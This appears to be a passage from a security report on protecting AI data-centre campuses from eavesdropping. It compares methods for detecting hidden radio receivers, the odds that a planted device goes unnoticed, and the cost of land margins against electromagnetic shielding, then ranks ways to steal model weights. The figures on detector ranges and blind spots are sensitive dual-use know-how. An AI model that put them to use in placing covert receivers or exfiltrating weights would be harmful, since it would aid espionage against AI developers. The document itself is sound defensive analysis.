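A receiver that only listens doesn't deliberately transmit anything, so guards can't find it by scanning for transmissions, but it still needs electricity. A receiver that draws 10 watts uses about 88 kilowatt-hours in a year, which would take roughly 440 kilograms of lithium batteries to store. A device that stays for months therefore needs mains power, a solar panel or someone to bring fresh batteries. Guards can look for solar panels and for unexplained wires leading from barns, pumps and street lights. These searches are much less useful against a device left for a short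 time, because enough batteries for a day weigh only about a kilogram.

The antenna needs a fairly clear path to a data hall. The campus operator can work out in advance which roofs, slopes and hedges have such a path, and search those places most often. However, radio waves pass easily through plastic, so the antenna can be hidden in a plastic shell, and guards may see only what looks like a stump or a rock.

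The data also has to reach the spy. The device can easily store it, since a year of collection at 1 bit per second fills only about 4 megabytes. Someone then has to come back for the device, which gives guards another chance to notice them, or the device has to transmit what it has recorded, which guards might detect. *Side Channels* explains that the better surveillance receivers sweep from about 10 kilohertz to 3 gigahertz every few tens of seconds, looking for signals that don't come from broadcasters, police or aircraft. These receivers are less effective against bugs that use the same frequencies and protocols as mobile phones. A phone signal from an empty field should stand out more than one in a city, but some farm machinery and wildlife cameras also use the mobile network.

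### Listening for the receiver itself

Most radio receivers contain a local oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady tone used to shift the incoming signal to a lower frequency. A little of that tone leaks out through the antenna. Britain's television detector vans supposedly used this leakage to find households with a television but no licence. *Side Channels* treats the vans as real direction-finding equipment, but Chaman, Wang and colleagues (2018) are sceptical in *Ghostbuster*, noting that the BBC refuses to explain how the vans work and that nobody has used the detectors to prosecute a licence dodger.

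A receiver can in principle be detected by the signal that leaks from its oscillator, even if the TV detector vans were a bluff. Mukherjee and Swindlehurst worked out the theory for detecting eavesdroppers this way in *On the Detection of Passive Eavesdroppers in the MIMO Wiretap Channel* (2013). Their method requires other nearby radios to pause while the detector listens. Chaman and colleagues avoided this pause by using several antennas to cancel out the other transmissions.

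In tests in an office building, the method detected software-defined radios, which are flexible laboratory receivers, with more than 95% accuracy at up to 5 metres, and ordinary Wi-Fi cards with 89% accuracy at up to 1 metre. When nothing else was transmitting, a software-defined radio's leakage was still about 10 dB above the noise at 14 metres after a hundredth of a second of listening. Listening for a full second would add 20 dB, enough in free space to extend the range to 140 metres. An operator shouldn't plan on that range, because it assumes a perfectly steady oscillator and no interference.

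The method has other limits at a campus. The detector must monitor the right frequency, which depends on the receiver's design and tuning. It also can't distinguish a spy's receiver from a legitimate one, so the operator must know how many legitimate receivers are in range. This is easier at a site that bans wireless devices than in an ordinary office. Finally, the software-defined radios leaked far more than the Wi-Fi cards, whose circuits are designed to minimise leakage, and a spy agency's receiver could leak less than either.

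A receiver's digital circuits also leak electromagnetic signals. In *SpyDir*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the emanations from processors and memory to locate two models of spy camera that didn't transmit. In a laboratory 5 metres square and full of other electronics, they located a camera to within about 20 centimetres on average, using measurements from five positions. The system found the camera's direction reliably at up to about 2 metres. Beyond that the errors rose sharply, though it could still give a rough direction at 3.6 metres. A defender using this method has to pick up faint emanations from a distance, as a spy outside a data hall does, and a small battery-powered device is a much weaker source than a rack of AI chips.

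In *EarFisher*, Shen and Huang made Wi-Fi eavesdroppers easier to detect by sending bait traffic over the network. An eavesdropper's computer had to process the bait, which increased the emissions from its memory. An operator could try something similar by switching a harmless test signal on and off inside a hall. But if a receiver records continuously regardless of the signal, its emissions might not change.

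### Nonlinear junction detectors

A nonlinear junction detector, also called a harmonic radar, transmits a radio signal and detects responses at a multiple of that signal's frequency, usually double. Transistors and diodes produce such a response, but wood, soil and plasterboard generally don't. The detector works even on a device that is switched off, so it can find a receiver that emits nothing.

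Its main weakness is range. In the free-space equation used by Bajić (2017), in *Propagation Model of Harmonic Radar for Detection the Nonlinear Contacts*, the response at double the frequency follows

received power ∝ P² / R⁶,

where P is the transmitted power and R is the distance. Doubling the distance cuts the response to a sixty-fourth, and the transmitter needs eight times the power to make up for it. In practice, extra power also increases the noise from the detector's own components.

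Perez, Arguello and colleagues, in *Evaluating the practical range of harmonic radar to detect smart electronics*, tested six small devices in a chamber that blocks outside signals. They detected all six every time at up to 5 centimetres. At distances up to 60 centimetres, they detected a pedometer 82% of the time and one of two smart plugs 67% of the time. They detected a thermometer only at close range. A cork and an empty can caused false alarms about 5% of the time. With a stronger set-up, they detected a laptop at 2 metres, the furthest the chamber allowed, and took outdoor measurements at up to 1.74 metres. Nothing stood between the detector and the devices, so a receiver behind a wall or under soil could be harder to find.

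Equipment for finding bombs has a longer range. Bajić analysed tests on electronics of the kind used to trigger homemade bombs, such as mobile phones, and modelled hand-held searches at up to 20 to 30 metres with a 200-watt transmitter. But at some distances, the signal reflected from the ground cancels the direct one. In one example, this left gaps in detection covering 28% to 46% of the distance between 4 and 12 metres, depending on how much signal loss the searcher can tolerate. The range also varied considerably with the direction the device faced. A guard should therefore scan a hedge from several positions.

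*Side Channels* warns that these detectors are little help when a bug is in or near legitimate equipment, and that some expensive bugs give no response. Corroded metal joints can respond, so an old wire fence may cause false alarms.

### How long a sweep takes

These ranges determine how far guards must walk during a search. The table covers only the margin around the earlier block of data halls, which measures 500 by 1,000 metres. It assumes that guards walk at 3 kilometres an hour in parallel lanes, each twice as wide as the detector's range.

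| Detector's range | 120 m margin | 1,200 m margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m (harmonic radar, laptop) | 101 km, 34 hours | 2,031 km, 677 hours |
| 5 m (oscillator leakage, software-defined radio) | 41 km, 14 hours | 812 km, 271 hours |
| 20 m (harmonic radar, bomb electronics) | 10 km, 3 hours | 203 km, 68 hours |

With a 2-metre range, one guard would need most of a working week to cover the smaller margin, and the larger one would need about 17 guards working full time. Both figures assume the detector works at walking pace, but Chen and colleagues recorded for 50 seconds at each position. If a detector with a 2-metre range needed that long, the 120-metre margin would take at least 32,000 stops and 450 hours. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, guards would then search about 1,600 places where there was nothing to find.

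Short-range detectors are better for examining a suspicious spot than for searching a whole field, so the operator needs other methods to find those spots.

### Looking for changes

Security teams can find new equipment by photographing the same ground every week and comparing the pictures. If each pixel covers 2 centimetres, a box 30 centimetres wide is 15 pixels across, large enough for software to flag. The comparison would also show equipment disguised as a tree stump, even if guards couldn't tell that the stump didn't match the nearby trees.

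Comparing new pictures with earlier ones works best on mown grass or bare soil. Crops, fallen leaves, snow and building work constantly change how the ground looks. A camera above the trees can't see the ground beneath them. Anything already there when the first pictures were taken will look normal, so the operator should search the land thoroughly before relying on the pictures.

Thermal cameras look for the heat that electronics give off. The temperature difference between a small box and the surrounding air is roughly

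ΔT = P / (h × A),

where P is the power in watts, A is the box's surface area and h is the rate at which it loses heat, about 10 watts per square metre per degree in light wind. A 10-watt receiver in a 20-centimetre cube would be about 4°C warmer than the air, and a 1-watt receiver only 0.4°C warmer. Sunshine can heat a stone by much more than that, so the best time to look is just before dawn. Chen and colleagues note that hidden cameras may produce too little heat for thermal imaging to find them.

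Radar can help find buried equipment. Sandia, a US national laboratory, developed a drone-mounted radar called Copperhead, which had been detecting roadside bombs in Afghanistan and Iraq since 2009, according to Mobility Engineering's *Army to Get New IED Detector Technology*. Copperhead is a synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from along the flight path into a detailed image. Comparing images from two flights can reveal soil that someone disturbed between them. This would be more useful over an unused field than beside a data hall under construction, where diggers move the soil every day.

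Ground-penetrating radar sends pulses into the soil and records echoes from buried objects. An operator, who usually pushes the radar on a cart, can check a suspicious patch without digging. Wet clay absorbs much of the signal, and stones, roots and old pipes produce echoes of their own.

### Fibre that senses footsteps and digging

All these methods look for a device that is already in place, but a buried optical fibre can alert guards while someone is installing a device. In distributed acoustic sensing, equipment at one end of the fibre sends in laser pulses and measures the light that scatters back. A footstep or a spade stretches the fibre slightly, which changes the scattered light. The time the light takes to return shows where the disturbance occurred.

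A single fibre-sensing system can cover a long boundary. A loop around the 120-metre margin would be about 3.8 kilometres, and one around the 1,200-metre margin about 10.5 kilometres. *SagnacAssisted Enhanced OTDR for Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (2026) describes trials on a 10-kilometre fibre, with one set-up on a fence and another in sandy soil. The data included about 2,500 samples each of digging by hand and walking. The evaluation counts nuisance alarms as well as missed events, because harmless disturbances are far more common than real threats in long-term monitoring.

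Ordinary telecoms fibre can also serve as a sensor. In a field trial, *Pressure Wave Detection and Localization in Deployed Underground Fiber* (2024) located hammer blows near a fibre already in the ground, but also picked up a building's air conditioning. An AI campus has far more cooling equipment, so a fibre by the fence should work better than one beside the data halls.

The position of a vibration source along the fibre is easier to determine than its distance from the fibre. *Buried Fiber-Optic Geolocalization with Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (2026) modelled a vehicle driving past a fibre. The vibration pattern widened as the vehicle's path moved further away, but this levelled off at about 4 metres. After an alarm, guards may therefore know which stretch of fence to visit but not whether the person was inside the fence or on the public verge.

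A fibre can't detect a stationary box, and it may miss one that a drone sets down gently. It also can't distinguish a spy from an authorized contractor. But when it does work, guards can start searching a small area within minutes.

### Patrols and a register of every box

A rural campus has many legitimate outdoor electronics, including pump controllers, weather stations, electricity meters, traffic counters and water-level sensors. A guard who finds a grey box on a post usually can't tell by looking whether it belongs there.

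An asset register solves much of this problem by listing every device with its photograph, exact position, owner, purpose and a contact who can confirm the details at night. The guard then only has to check whether the box is on the list. Perez and colleagues propose something similar for secure buildings, with regular sweeps for missing or unknown devices. The register also helps when guards use nonlinear junction detectors or search for oscillator leakage, because they know which responses to expect.

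The register won't reveal a receiver hidden inside a registered box, so guards should put numbered seals on the boxes and have the owners open them for inspection from time to time. This may take some negotiation with the electricity company. The register can cover a neighbour's land only if the neighbour cooperates.

Guards who find a strange device should leave it where it is, because it could contain explosives and moving it could destroy evidence. They should photograph it, call the police and watch it constantly so that it doesn't disappear overnight, as the antenna in Japan did. The police may want to leave the device in place to see who comes for it, as Russia apparently did with the British rock. If they do, the operator should pause sensitive work in the nearest hall. Whether or not the device stays, the operator should replace any cryptographic keys it might have captured.

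### The chance that a device survives

Suppose guards search the margin every week, and each search has a 0.3 probability of finding a hidden device. If the searches are independent, the probability that the device goes unfound after n searches is 0.7ⁿ, which is about 6% after eight weeks. On average, guards need about 3.3 searches to find it.

The table compares this with what a device could collect if someone planted it just after a search.

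| Weeks | Chance it is still hidden | Collected at 1 bit/s | Collected at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 2,400 keys | 76 GB |
| 4 | 24% | 9,500 keys | 302 GB |
| 8 | 6% | 18,900 keys | 605 GB |
| 13 | 1% | 30,700 keys | 983 GB |

Weekly searches offer almost no protection for a 256-bit key, which would leak within minutes even at 1 bit per second. Even a search that never missed a device would usually come too late. The searches protect a terabyte of weights well at both rates. Even at 1 megabit per second, the leak would take 13 weeks, and only 1% of devices would go undetected that long. A 70-billion-parameter model would leak at that speed before the first search.

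### A device the search cannot see

The 6% figure depends on every search having a fair chance of finding the device. Searches for a Soviet bug in Moscow did not have that chance. In 1946 Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States, which hung in the office at the ambassador's residence until 1952. *Side Channels* explains that the carving contained a hollow cavity that worked as a microphone only when someone outside the building aimed microwaves at it.

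According to ASIS International's *A Trojan Seal* (2010), an allied security team hunting for bugs like the Great Seal bug tore an office down to its frame and found nothing. Two American specialists came from Paris, also found nothing, and concluded that the Soviets had removed the device. The Great Seal bug was an indoor microphone, so it would be useless for eavesdropping on a data hall. But the specialists' mistake is easy to repeat, because a search that finds nothing may mean either that there is no device or that the searchers have the wrong tools.

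If the search cannot see a particular kind of device at all, the chance that it survives eight weeks is 100%. Usually the operator won't know which kind to expect. If q is the probability that a hidden device is of the invisible kind, its chance of surviving eight searches is

q + (1 − q) × 0.7⁸.

If guards cannot see 20% of devices (q = 20%), the chance that a device remains after eight searches is about 25%, four times the original figure. More searching barely helps, because that chance can never fall below 20%. If a device is still there after eight clean searches, there is an 81% chance that it is one the guards cannot see.

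Adding a second detection method helps more than improving the first. Doubling the weekly detection probability from 0.3 to 0.6 would reduce a device's chance of survival only from 25% to 20%. Keeping the first method as it is and adding a weak second one, with only a 0.1 weekly probability of finding a device of either kind, would reduce it to about 11%. It therefore makes sense to pair a nonlinear junction detector with weekly photographs, which can show electronics that give the detector no response.

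The operator can measure the detection probability, 0.3 in this example, by having a separate team hide harmless dummy devices and counting how many the guards find. If they find 6 out of 20, the best estimate is 0.3, but the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.54. The chance that a device goes unfound for eight weeks could then be as high as 36% or as low as 0.2%. The dummies should also vary, with some buried, some on roofs, some inside registered boxes and some with no electronics in them. If guards find all the boxes on posts and none of the buried ones, the average is a poor estimate for either type.

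## Whether to buy land or shielding

In the earlier example, eight weekly searches had a one-in-four chance of missing a hidden device. Shielding weakens the signal before it reaches any receiver, including one that guards never find. An operator with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on land and how much on shielding.

### What follows from the three premises

If all three premises are true, nobody can steal anything useful through the air. The campus still needs filters, because a signal on a power line can travel past any margin. Even where distance could replace the rest of the shielding, the land might cost more.

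In free space, 20 dB of shielding reduces the signal as much as a tenfold increase in distance, which would require a hundred times the land around one small source. Around the earlier block of 500 by 1,000 metres, widening the margin from 120 to 1,200 metres requires only twenty times as much land, an increase of about 1,900 acres.

Low-frequency magnetic fields take much less land for the same 20 dB, while no amount of land helps against a drone directly overhead.

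### The price of land

US cropland averages $6,020 an acre, according to USDA's *Land Values 2026 Summary* (2026), so 1,900 acres would cost about $11 million. Prices vary widely, and surveys differ even within one state. For Indiana, USDA gives $8,600 an acre for cropland, while Purdue University (2026) gives $12,121 for average farmland and $27,260 for land moving out of farming.

Mauro (2026), in *Where value is created in data center land*, reports prices for data centre land from $28,000 an acre in underserved markets to a median of $2.8 million an acre in Northern Virginia. The best predictor of price is how much electricity the utility has committed to the site. Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) describes a widening price gap between land with power and land without it.

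The operator may have to pay more than farm prices for a security margin, even though the land needs no electricity, because the neighbours know who is buying. Mauro also found that sites within half a mile of a high-voltage substation sell for about twice as much as similar sites two to five miles away, and much of the margin may be that close to the campus's own substation.

Some owners won't sell. In Kentucky, a company planning a 2.2-gigawatt campus offered $33 million for a 650-acre farm, according to GlobeSt's *Some Farmers Are Rejecting Massive Data Center Buyouts* (2026). The owner refused, though the offer was about $51,000 an acre, nine times the state's average for farm property. Other farmers have turned down as much as $120,000 an acre.

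### The price of a shielded hall

No published figure covers a shielded gigawatt campus, but two older sources on smaller buildings allow a rough estimate. The example uses three single-storey halls of 550,000 square feet each, as planned at Saline.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) was a budgeting tool for rooms that handle intelligence secrets. It added 100% to the cost of an ordinary office for a room that needed TEMPEST shielding and 30% for one that needed only soundproofing. At the sample office cost of $252.40 per square foot, the difference is about $177 per square foot. For the three halls, that is roughly $290 million at 2012 prices, or about $420 million adjusted for general inflation.

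IIT Research Institute's *Cost Assessment for Shielding of C3 Type Facilities* (1980) priced a welded steel shield for a military communications building of 60 by 200 feet. The shield was designed to protect against the electromagnetic pulse (EMP) from a nuclear explosion, but the same steel also blocks leaks. It cost just over $1 million, twice as much as the building, or about $30 per square foot of floor, wall and roof. If the three halls are 46 feet high, they have about 3.7 million square feet to shield. Prices have risen roughly fourfold since 1980, so shielding the halls would cost about $450 million.

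The two estimates agree partly by luck. The 1980 price excluded the filters and other protective devices on incoming lines, and neither building had to remove a gigawatt of heat. A third approach gives a wider range. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* reports construction costs of $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt, excluding chips. Interference Technology's *Data Centers Vulnerable to EMPs, Say Experts* quotes an estimate that pulse protection adds 5 to 8% to the cost of a new building. If that applies to the whole construction cost, protection would add between $0.4 billion and $1.9 billion to the cost of a gigawatt campus.

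IIT Research Institute set out to price steel shields of 30, 60 and 100 dB, but the thinnest sheet that welders could handle on site was already enough for 100 dB, so a welded shield was no cheaper for a customer who needed less. A shield made of sheets fastened with pins, with zinc sprayed over the seams, would have cost about half as much, but nobody had tested a building made that way.

Metal foil in the walls is cheaper still. It falls well short of the NSA's specification for shielded enclosures, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*. Meeting the specification requires metal on all six sides, with special doors and filters.

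### Cheaper enclosures around the racks

An operator can also shield the racks instead of the whole hall. In a May 2026 survey, MIRI's technical governance team proposes a sheet-metal box around each group of eight racks. Cables, water and air pass through ducts with at least two right-angle bends. Inside the box, a jammer masks any leaked signal with noise. Because the jammer's noise is known exactly, a sensor can subtract it and check for unauthorized transmissions.

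MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the racks at $4 million each. If a gigawatt supplies about 6,000 racks, the parts for a gigawatt would cost $26 million to $113 million. The raw metal for each box costs less than $450, and power filters are probably the largest expense. An operator that bought land instead would still have to pay for filters. The figures come from a three-week project, and MIRI expects potential users to build a prototype and attack it before trusting the design.

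The survey is about enforcing AI agreements, so the suspected cheat is the company or country that owns the data centre, and the defenders are visiting inspectors. The physics also applies to an operator that fears outside spies, because a metal box weakens a signal whoever sends it. The operator's job is easier in one respect, since it can open its own racks whenever it likes.

Two other assumptions don't carry over to espionage. A cheating owner loses if inspectors catch it once, so it has reason to avoid risk, but a foreign spy service that loses a receiver can try again. MIRI contrasts its problem with ordinary security, where a single mistake defeats the defender. The few kilobits per second of leakage that the survey tolerates would also be disastrous if they carried cryptographic keys.

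Distance can help with the leak that remains. Suppose a receiver 3 metres from the boxes could collect 5 kilobits per second. In free space, one 300 metres away would collect about half a bit per second. At that rate, collecting a terabyte of weights would take 500,000 years, but collecting a 256-bit key would take less than nine minutes.

The low estimate also excludes staffing costs. MIRI notes that guards and inspections cost extra, and that each search of ten racks for hidden parts could leave tens of millions of dollars of hardware disassembled or destroyed.

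### Where the comparison turns

The table compares the cost of extra land with $450 million of welded steel. It assumes the campus already has a 120-metre margin, and the last column shows how wide the margin would be if the extra land cost as much as the steel.

| Land | Price per acre | Cost of 20 dB (1,900 acres) | Margin when land costs as much as steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average US cropland | $6,020 | $11 million | 9.4 km |
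| Average Indiana farmland | $12,121 | $23 million | 6.5 km |
| Data-centre land, cheapest markets | $28,000 | $53 million | 4.1 km |
| Refused offer in Kentucky | About $51,000 | $97 million | 3.0 km |
| Highest refused offer | $120,000 | $230 million | 1.8 km |
| Data-centre land, Northern Virginia | $2.8 million | $5.3 billion | 270 m |

For an operator that needs only 20 dB more, farmland is far cheaper than a welded hall and may be cheaper than the boxes around the racks. If the boxes provide at least 20 dB, land is cheaper than they are below about $14,000 an acre and more expensive above about $59,000.

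Shielding becomes cheaper than land when the site needs another 20 dB. Getting that from distance means widening the margin from 1,200 metres to 12 kilometres, which takes another 119,000 acres and would cost more than $700 million even at the average price of cropland. The steel provides the same 20 dB at no extra cost.

The choice therefore depends on how strong the leak is. In the earlier worked example, a single server in an ordinary building needed 22 dB more attenuation at 120 metres, and a 1,200-metre margin nearly provided it. Ten thousand machines sending the same signal needed 62 dB, which no realistic purchase of land provides. An operator that buys land before measuring its equipment's emissions may find that it needed shielding instead.

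### Running costs and other benefits

A large margin costs more to search than to buy, at least at farmland prices. With a detector that works at 2 metres, searching a 1,200-metre margin on every side took 677 hours. At $40 an hour, weekly searches would cost $1.4 million a year, or $28 million over 20 years, compared with $11 million for the extra land.

Land also has uses besides security, and the operator can sell it later. USDA reports that US cropland prices have risen 80% since 2012. But an operator that pays nine times the farm price might not get its money back. Purdue University found that Indiana land moving out of farming lost 6% of its value in the year to June 2026.

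A wide margin keeps a vehicle bomb further from the halls. DoD (2026), the US military's price guide for new buildings, includes basic protection against attack only for buildings far enough from possible explosions. Where that distance isn't available, stronger construction costs extra. A margin also makes the campus quieter for its neighbours and leaves space for more halls.

Shielding weakens the signal reaching receivers that are too close for distance to give much protection, such as one on the hall's roof, in a lorry at the loading bay or in a contractor's cabin 30 metres away. It doesn't depend on a neighbour's consent or a sheriff's response time. A suitably designed shield can also protect the machines from an electromagnetic pulse.

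But a shield wears out. WBDG, an online guide to the design of US government buildings, warns that rust, worn door seals and careless forklift driving can open gaps in it. Builders often provide 20 to 40 dB more shielding than required so that the shield can deteriorate for longer before it needs repair. IIT Research Institute budgeted $142,500 for 20 years of inspections, tests and replacement doors, about a seventh of the price of the shield.

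A shielded hall still needs a modest margin around it, because low-frequency magnetic fields like MagWhisper's pass through even an intact shield. MIRI cites another such channel, ODINI, which sent 40 bits per second through a metal enclosure to a receiver 1.5 metres away.

Delay may matter more than any of these prices. Six thousand racks at $4 million each cost $24 billion. Over a five-year life they lose about $400 million of value a month, nearly the estimated price of the welded shields. MIRI found that manufacturers mostly make suitable power filters by hand and to order, so a late decision to shield could leave racks idle while the filters are built. IIT Research Institute also estimated that adding a shield to an existing building costs 1.5 to 2 times as much as including it from the start.

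### How rare attacks are

Anderson argues against heavy shielding because, in practice, there are "almost no attacks" except at close range on valuable targets such as embassies. *Side Channels* adds that shielding was expensive partly because of the work that came with it. Filtering and then keeping track of the hundreds of cables that leave an air base's operations room can cost millions.

The exceptions were serious, though. In 1960 British scientists noticed that enciphered messages from the French embassy carried a faint trace of the plaintext, and built equipment to recover it. The Soviet Union became so good at exploiting stray signals that the Americans and British temporarily went back to manual one-time pads for their most secret messages. They then put cipher machines in shielded rooms at vulnerable embassies.

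A short list of known attacks is also weak evidence that few took place, because a receiver that only listens leaves no trace in the target's records. An air-gapped campus with a leading model is closed to ordinary hacking, is a very valuable target, and may have a public road within 100 metres. It looks more like Anderson's exception than the ordinary government office that didn't need its shielding.

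Thiergart and colleagues ask for shielding because they plan for attacks by the most capable states. They describe an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with knowledge years ahead of what is public and a budget of up to $1 billion. At $120,000 an acre, such an opponent could buy a 12-acre plot beside the campus for less than 0.2% of that budget. It could also develop receivers that work beyond published ranges, which would undermine a fixed distance margin more easily than a shield with 40 dB to spare.

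The disagreement is mainly about which attacker to expect. A company worried about competitors or criminals has little reason to put welded shielding around its halls, since neither group has much history of using emanations. A company that expects a state to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on stealing its model should take the SL5 view, and $450 million is only about 1% of the cost of a gigawatt campus's chips and buildings.

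Both positions allow shielding only part of a campus, most obviously the outermost racks and the machines that hold cryptographic keys. The SL5 design makes it harder to shield only the machines with keys, because Thiergart and colleagues want data to stay encrypted until it is inside the AI chips. This protects the data from anyone who taps a cable, but it also puts keys in every rack.

### Easier ways to steal the same secrets

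Even a state with excellent receivers will probably try something simpler first. The table compares four ways to steal a terabyte of weights.

| Route | What the spy needs | Time to take a terabyte | Effect of an air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | A way into the network | About 2 hours at 1 Gbit/s | Blocks the direct route |
| Insider | Someone with access | As long as it takes to copy and carry out a memory card | None |
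| Tampered hardware with a covert channel | Access to a supplier and a nearby receiver | 3 months at 1 Mbit/s, 250 years at 1 kbit/s | None |
| Accidental emanations | A nearby receiver | Nobody has publicly shown that it is possible | None |

Network intrusion is the greatest danger at a campus connected to the internet. IAPS reports that Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected in critical US networks for months or even years. At an air-gapped campus, insiders are the greatest danger, followed by tampered hardware. Accidental emanations are the least serious threat to model weights, but they may be a more serious threat to a model's structure, which ModelSpy recovered from several metres away.

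Known incidents fit this order. According to IAPS, OpenAI suffered a significant breach in 2023 and didn't notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker acted alone and had no link to a foreign government. Neither that breach nor the alleged bugging of an OpenAI meeting room in 2026 involved a computer's emanations. But most AI companies don't have to report incidents, so the public record is incomplete.

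The experts in RAND's 2024 study disagreed about how much emanations mattered, but IAPS calls side channels one of the neglected threats that most urgently need work. This is consistent with the ranking above, since a threat can be less likely than hacking and still deserve more research because few people have studied it. Chip designs are secret, so it is hard for outsiders to measure how much information AI hardware leaks.

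The other routes need different defences. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running finished models, with strictly separated systems, fixed software, limited physical access and data diodes (links that carry information in only one direction). Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and two people present whenever anyone works near those systems. Without these measures, an operator would gain little from either 1,900 acres of land or a steel hall.

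Shielding makes the most difference against tampered hardware, because a hidden transmitter may send a much stronger signal than an accidental leak. In 1984 the US found bugs in sixteen IBM typewriters at its Moscow embassy. According to *Side Channels*, each bug stored eight key presses and then transmitted them in a burst. A shielded room could have blocked the transmissions, provided its builders were trustworthy. The US later abandoned a new embassy building in Moscow after finding large numbers of microphones in its structure.

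Watching the builders can cost more than the secure construction. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' sample budget for an unshielded secure room in the United States lists $202 per square foot for special construction and $227 per square foot for security staff and administration.
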